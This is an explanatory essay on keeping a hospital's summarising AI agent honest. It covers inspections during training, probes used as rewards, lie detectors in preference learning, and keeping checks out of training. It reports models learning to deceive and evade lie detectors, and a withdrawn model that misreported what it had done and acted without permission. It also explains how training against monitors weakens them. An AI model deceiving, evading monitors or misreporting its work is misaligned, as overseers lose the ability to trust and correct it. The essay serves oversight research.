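The fault could also be bad luck. To check, the hospital can train two or three more agents from the same setup, changing only the random order of the letters. If only one of them drops allergies, chance probably played a part, and retraining is more reasonable. If they all do, retraining won't help without a repair.

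OpenAI had to make this kind of decision about a much larger model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and would press on with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

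This redoes only the last stage of training, which makes sense if the faults came from reinforcement learning but not if they were already in the base model. The case also shows that a developer will sometimes give up a finished model, although the reported evidence came from tests of the model's behaviour, not its internals.

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning at about the same time. According to thezvi, they include being able to roll back a run and investigating the root cause of any misalignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as generating data or grading other models, so they can remove its effects.

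Doctors' comparisons of a discarded agent's summaries are still useful, because they teach the reward model what to mark down. But if the hospital had used some of those summaries as examples for the next agent to imitate, the fault could survive the retraining, and the hospital could easily overlook this.

Somebody also has to be willing to discard the agent, even though by then the developers have spent months on it and the doctors like its summaries. According to IT之家, the OpenAI guidelines would let each of several senior managers veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The hospital could at least write down before the inspection which findings would rule the agent out, and give the decision to someone who didn't build it.

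### Checking while the agent trains

Because a deceptive model might trick a final inspection, Hubinger thought it would probably be necessary to build the checks into training and prevent deception from developing at all.

Developers can have the agent inspected at intervals during training and save a copy each time. Suppose training takes ten rounds and a fault appears in the fourth. If the inspectors catch it straight away, the developers can go back to the copy from round three and lose only one round. With a single inspection at the end, they might lose all ten, and a deceptive agent would have trained for six more rounds before anybody looked. But if the inspectors miss the fault in round four, the copy saved after that round will also have it.

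OpenAI similarly uses a model's behaviour to guide training. *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across the steps of a reinforcement-learning run and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors may miss misbehaviour.

Hubinger also describes relaxed adversarial training, in which the check becomes part of what the model learns from. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate while it improves the model at its task. In a simple version,

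total loss = task loss + λ × estimated probability of catastrophe

where λ sets how much the estimate counts. Suppose λ is 1, and one version of a model has a task loss of 0.50 and an estimated risk of 0.10, while another has 0.52 and 0.01. Their totals are 0.60 and 0.53, so training favours the safer version although it is slightly worse at the task.

Periodic inspection detects a problem only after it has developed in the model. Relaxed adversarial training could push the model away from deception throughout training. Hubinger suggests that here too the overseer might enforce myopia instead of looking for deception directly.

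If ordinary training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass an inspection, a developer who only inspects models and discards those that fail may never finish. Training the model to pass makes a pass more likely, but training against a detector can also make the detector less reliable. A higher pass rate is therefore beneficial only if the model has actually improved.

In most proposals that use relaxed adversarial training, the overseer is a person helped by a copy of the model. In narrow reward modelling, the person gives the signal without that help, and would struggle to make as many judgements as training needs. If an inspection takes a day, the hospital can't have one after each of several hundred training steps. An automatic detector would have to replace the inspector, and the most obvious candidate is a probe.

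### Using probes as a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations, which are invented facts that a language model states as if they were true. The researchers work at Goodfire, and they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their method worked as follows:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, picked out the factual claims and marked each as supported or hallucinated.
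2. The researchers trained probes to reproduce those marks from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, whose parameters never changed afterwards.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, the model in training had to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, also reading the frozen copy, scored the withdrawals and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

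After 360 training steps, the model hallucinated 58% less than the original. That figure applies with the monitoring probes still running, and with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
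| The corrections repair the hallucinations themselves | 13 |

Only the 10-point reduction comes from a change in what the model writes unaided. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the running text, the total reduction was 31%. The original model did about as well without training when it had the monitor and inserted its own corrections. So a hospital that wanted fewer invented facts might get a good part of the benefit by running a probe alongside the agent, without training on it.

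The monitor detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%. About two-thirds of all the hallucinations therefore went unrepaired, though inserting the corrections also prevented some later ones.

All of these figures depend on Gemini, which both labelled the data for the probes and judged the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn the same error, and the final score wouldn't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't provide an independent measure of the result.

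The probes seem to have kept working after being used as a reward. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to avoid making them. The reward probes also chose corrections equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, though they accept that this could change with more training.

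The method is cheap enough to use at every step. Scoring the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000. This low cost is the strongest practical argument for turning interpretability findings into a reward.

During training, however, these reward probes read the frozen copy's activations while it processes the trained model's text. They therefore evaluate the text rather than inspect the agent in the sense that Hubinger had in mind. Freezing the copy protects the probes because training can't alter it, but the probes then no longer examine the network that changes. They would not flag an agent that wrote accurate summaries only to get through training.

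The experiment is better evidence for a new kind of reward model. The hospital could train a probe to recognise statements that the letter doesn't support, and use its score alongside the doctors' preferences. The hospital would still have to inspect the agent separately.

### When a lie detector makes a model honest

Hallucinations are usually mistakes, whereas *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies answers that contradict information the model has been given. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

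The labellers were simulated. An ordinary labeller preferred the lie to the truth 73% of the time. But if a lie detector flagged the answer, a more careful and expensive labeller reviewed it and usually chose the truth. The researchers trained the detector, a simple probe on the middle layer of the original model, on 5% of the examples. They then used the resulting preferences to train language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how often the trained models lied.

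They compared DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers of its own and a reward model scores them. GRPO is the closer match to Hubinger's procedure. Three of the trained models gave these results on the same 100 questions:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
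|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic quality.

A stronger KL penalty brought GRPO's deception rate down towards zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies, but made much less difference when it caught about 90%. The stronger penalty helped only because the starting model was already fairly honest, so the hospital would have to establish that its own starting model is too.

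A detector can be made to catch more lies at little extra cost. When the researchers set theirs to flag one honest answer in 1,000, it caught about 68% of lies, and when they set it to flag one in 100, it caught about 91%. For the hospital, that change would mean nine more unnecessary reviews for every 1,000 honest summaries, or $72 at the earlier estimate of $8 each. In this experiment, training with the detector usually produced an honest model after the change, whereas before it could produce a mostly deceptive one.

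Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularisation towards an honest model, methods that explore less, such as DPO, and separate monitoring that is not used for labelling. Since DPO has no reward model to inspect, the hospital might prefer the other three.

They also tried GRPO with a reward model that had learned the simulated rewards more accurately. This generally led to more deception at a given detection rate. The detector made lying riskier, but the labels still favoured any lie it missed, and a more accurate reward model reproduces that preference more closely.

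The hospital's reviewers are better placed than those simulated labellers because they have the letter beside the summary, so they shouldn't prefer a summary that contradicts it. If they do prefer a false summary because it reads more smoothly, the best fix is to correct their judgements. A detector would then have to catch only the remaining mistakes.

The exact thresholds probably don't apply to other settings, because they come from one dataset, with a formula in place of human labellers, and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the approach would work for much larger models. Detectors that read activations tend to improve with model size, but larger models may learn from fewer undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave's detector, like Prasad's reward probes, read the original model rather than the one being trained, so neither experiment tests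 a training signal taken from the agent's internals as they change.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Once developers have trained on a check, a good result on it is weaker evidence than it was before. The hospital already keeps some letters out of the reward model's training for this reason, and it can keep some of its inspections out of training too.

The developers might divide the tests into two groups. They could use the first group freely to find faults, repair the reward or even train the agent. The second group would use different letters and, if possible, different tools and people. The inspectors would run it only on an agent that the developers wanted to release, and its results would never enter the reward.

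Even this check becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an agent fails and the inspectors explain why, the developers will repair that fault, and the next agent will be more likely to pass even if it has other faults. The inspectors then need new tests. But retraining after a failed inspection puts far less pressure on the check than training against it does. If only one in five agents would pass, choosing one that does amounts to about 2.3 bits of selection (log₂ 5), whereas a yes-or-no verdict on each of 10,000 summaries could give a training process up to 10,000 bits to learn from.

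This is a good reason to discard agents that fail the most important inspections, such as those for deception, and to train only against faults that people can also check for by reading the summary. If the hospital trains the agent to stop omitting allergies, a doctor can confirm the improvement by reading a stack of letters. There is no comparable way to check whether an agent that has learned to satisfy a deception probe has stopped being deceptive.

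OpenAI keeps some evidence out of training on similar grounds. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers, from automated graders. This is meant to keep models from evading the monitors that read this reasoning. The same argument applies to a probe that the hospital wants to keep trusting, even though the probe reads activations rather than text.

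OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before release. When OpenAI's auditing agents find a new kind of fault, the company may turn it into a fixed test for later models. These tests show whether an old fault has come back, but the auditors have to keep looking for new ones.

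Outside assessors can make it easier to keep inspection separate from training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals to monitor training runs. Goodfire's researchers have shown that probes can also serve as a reward, so a developer who hires such a firm should decide in advance which probes may be used in training and which are only for inspection.
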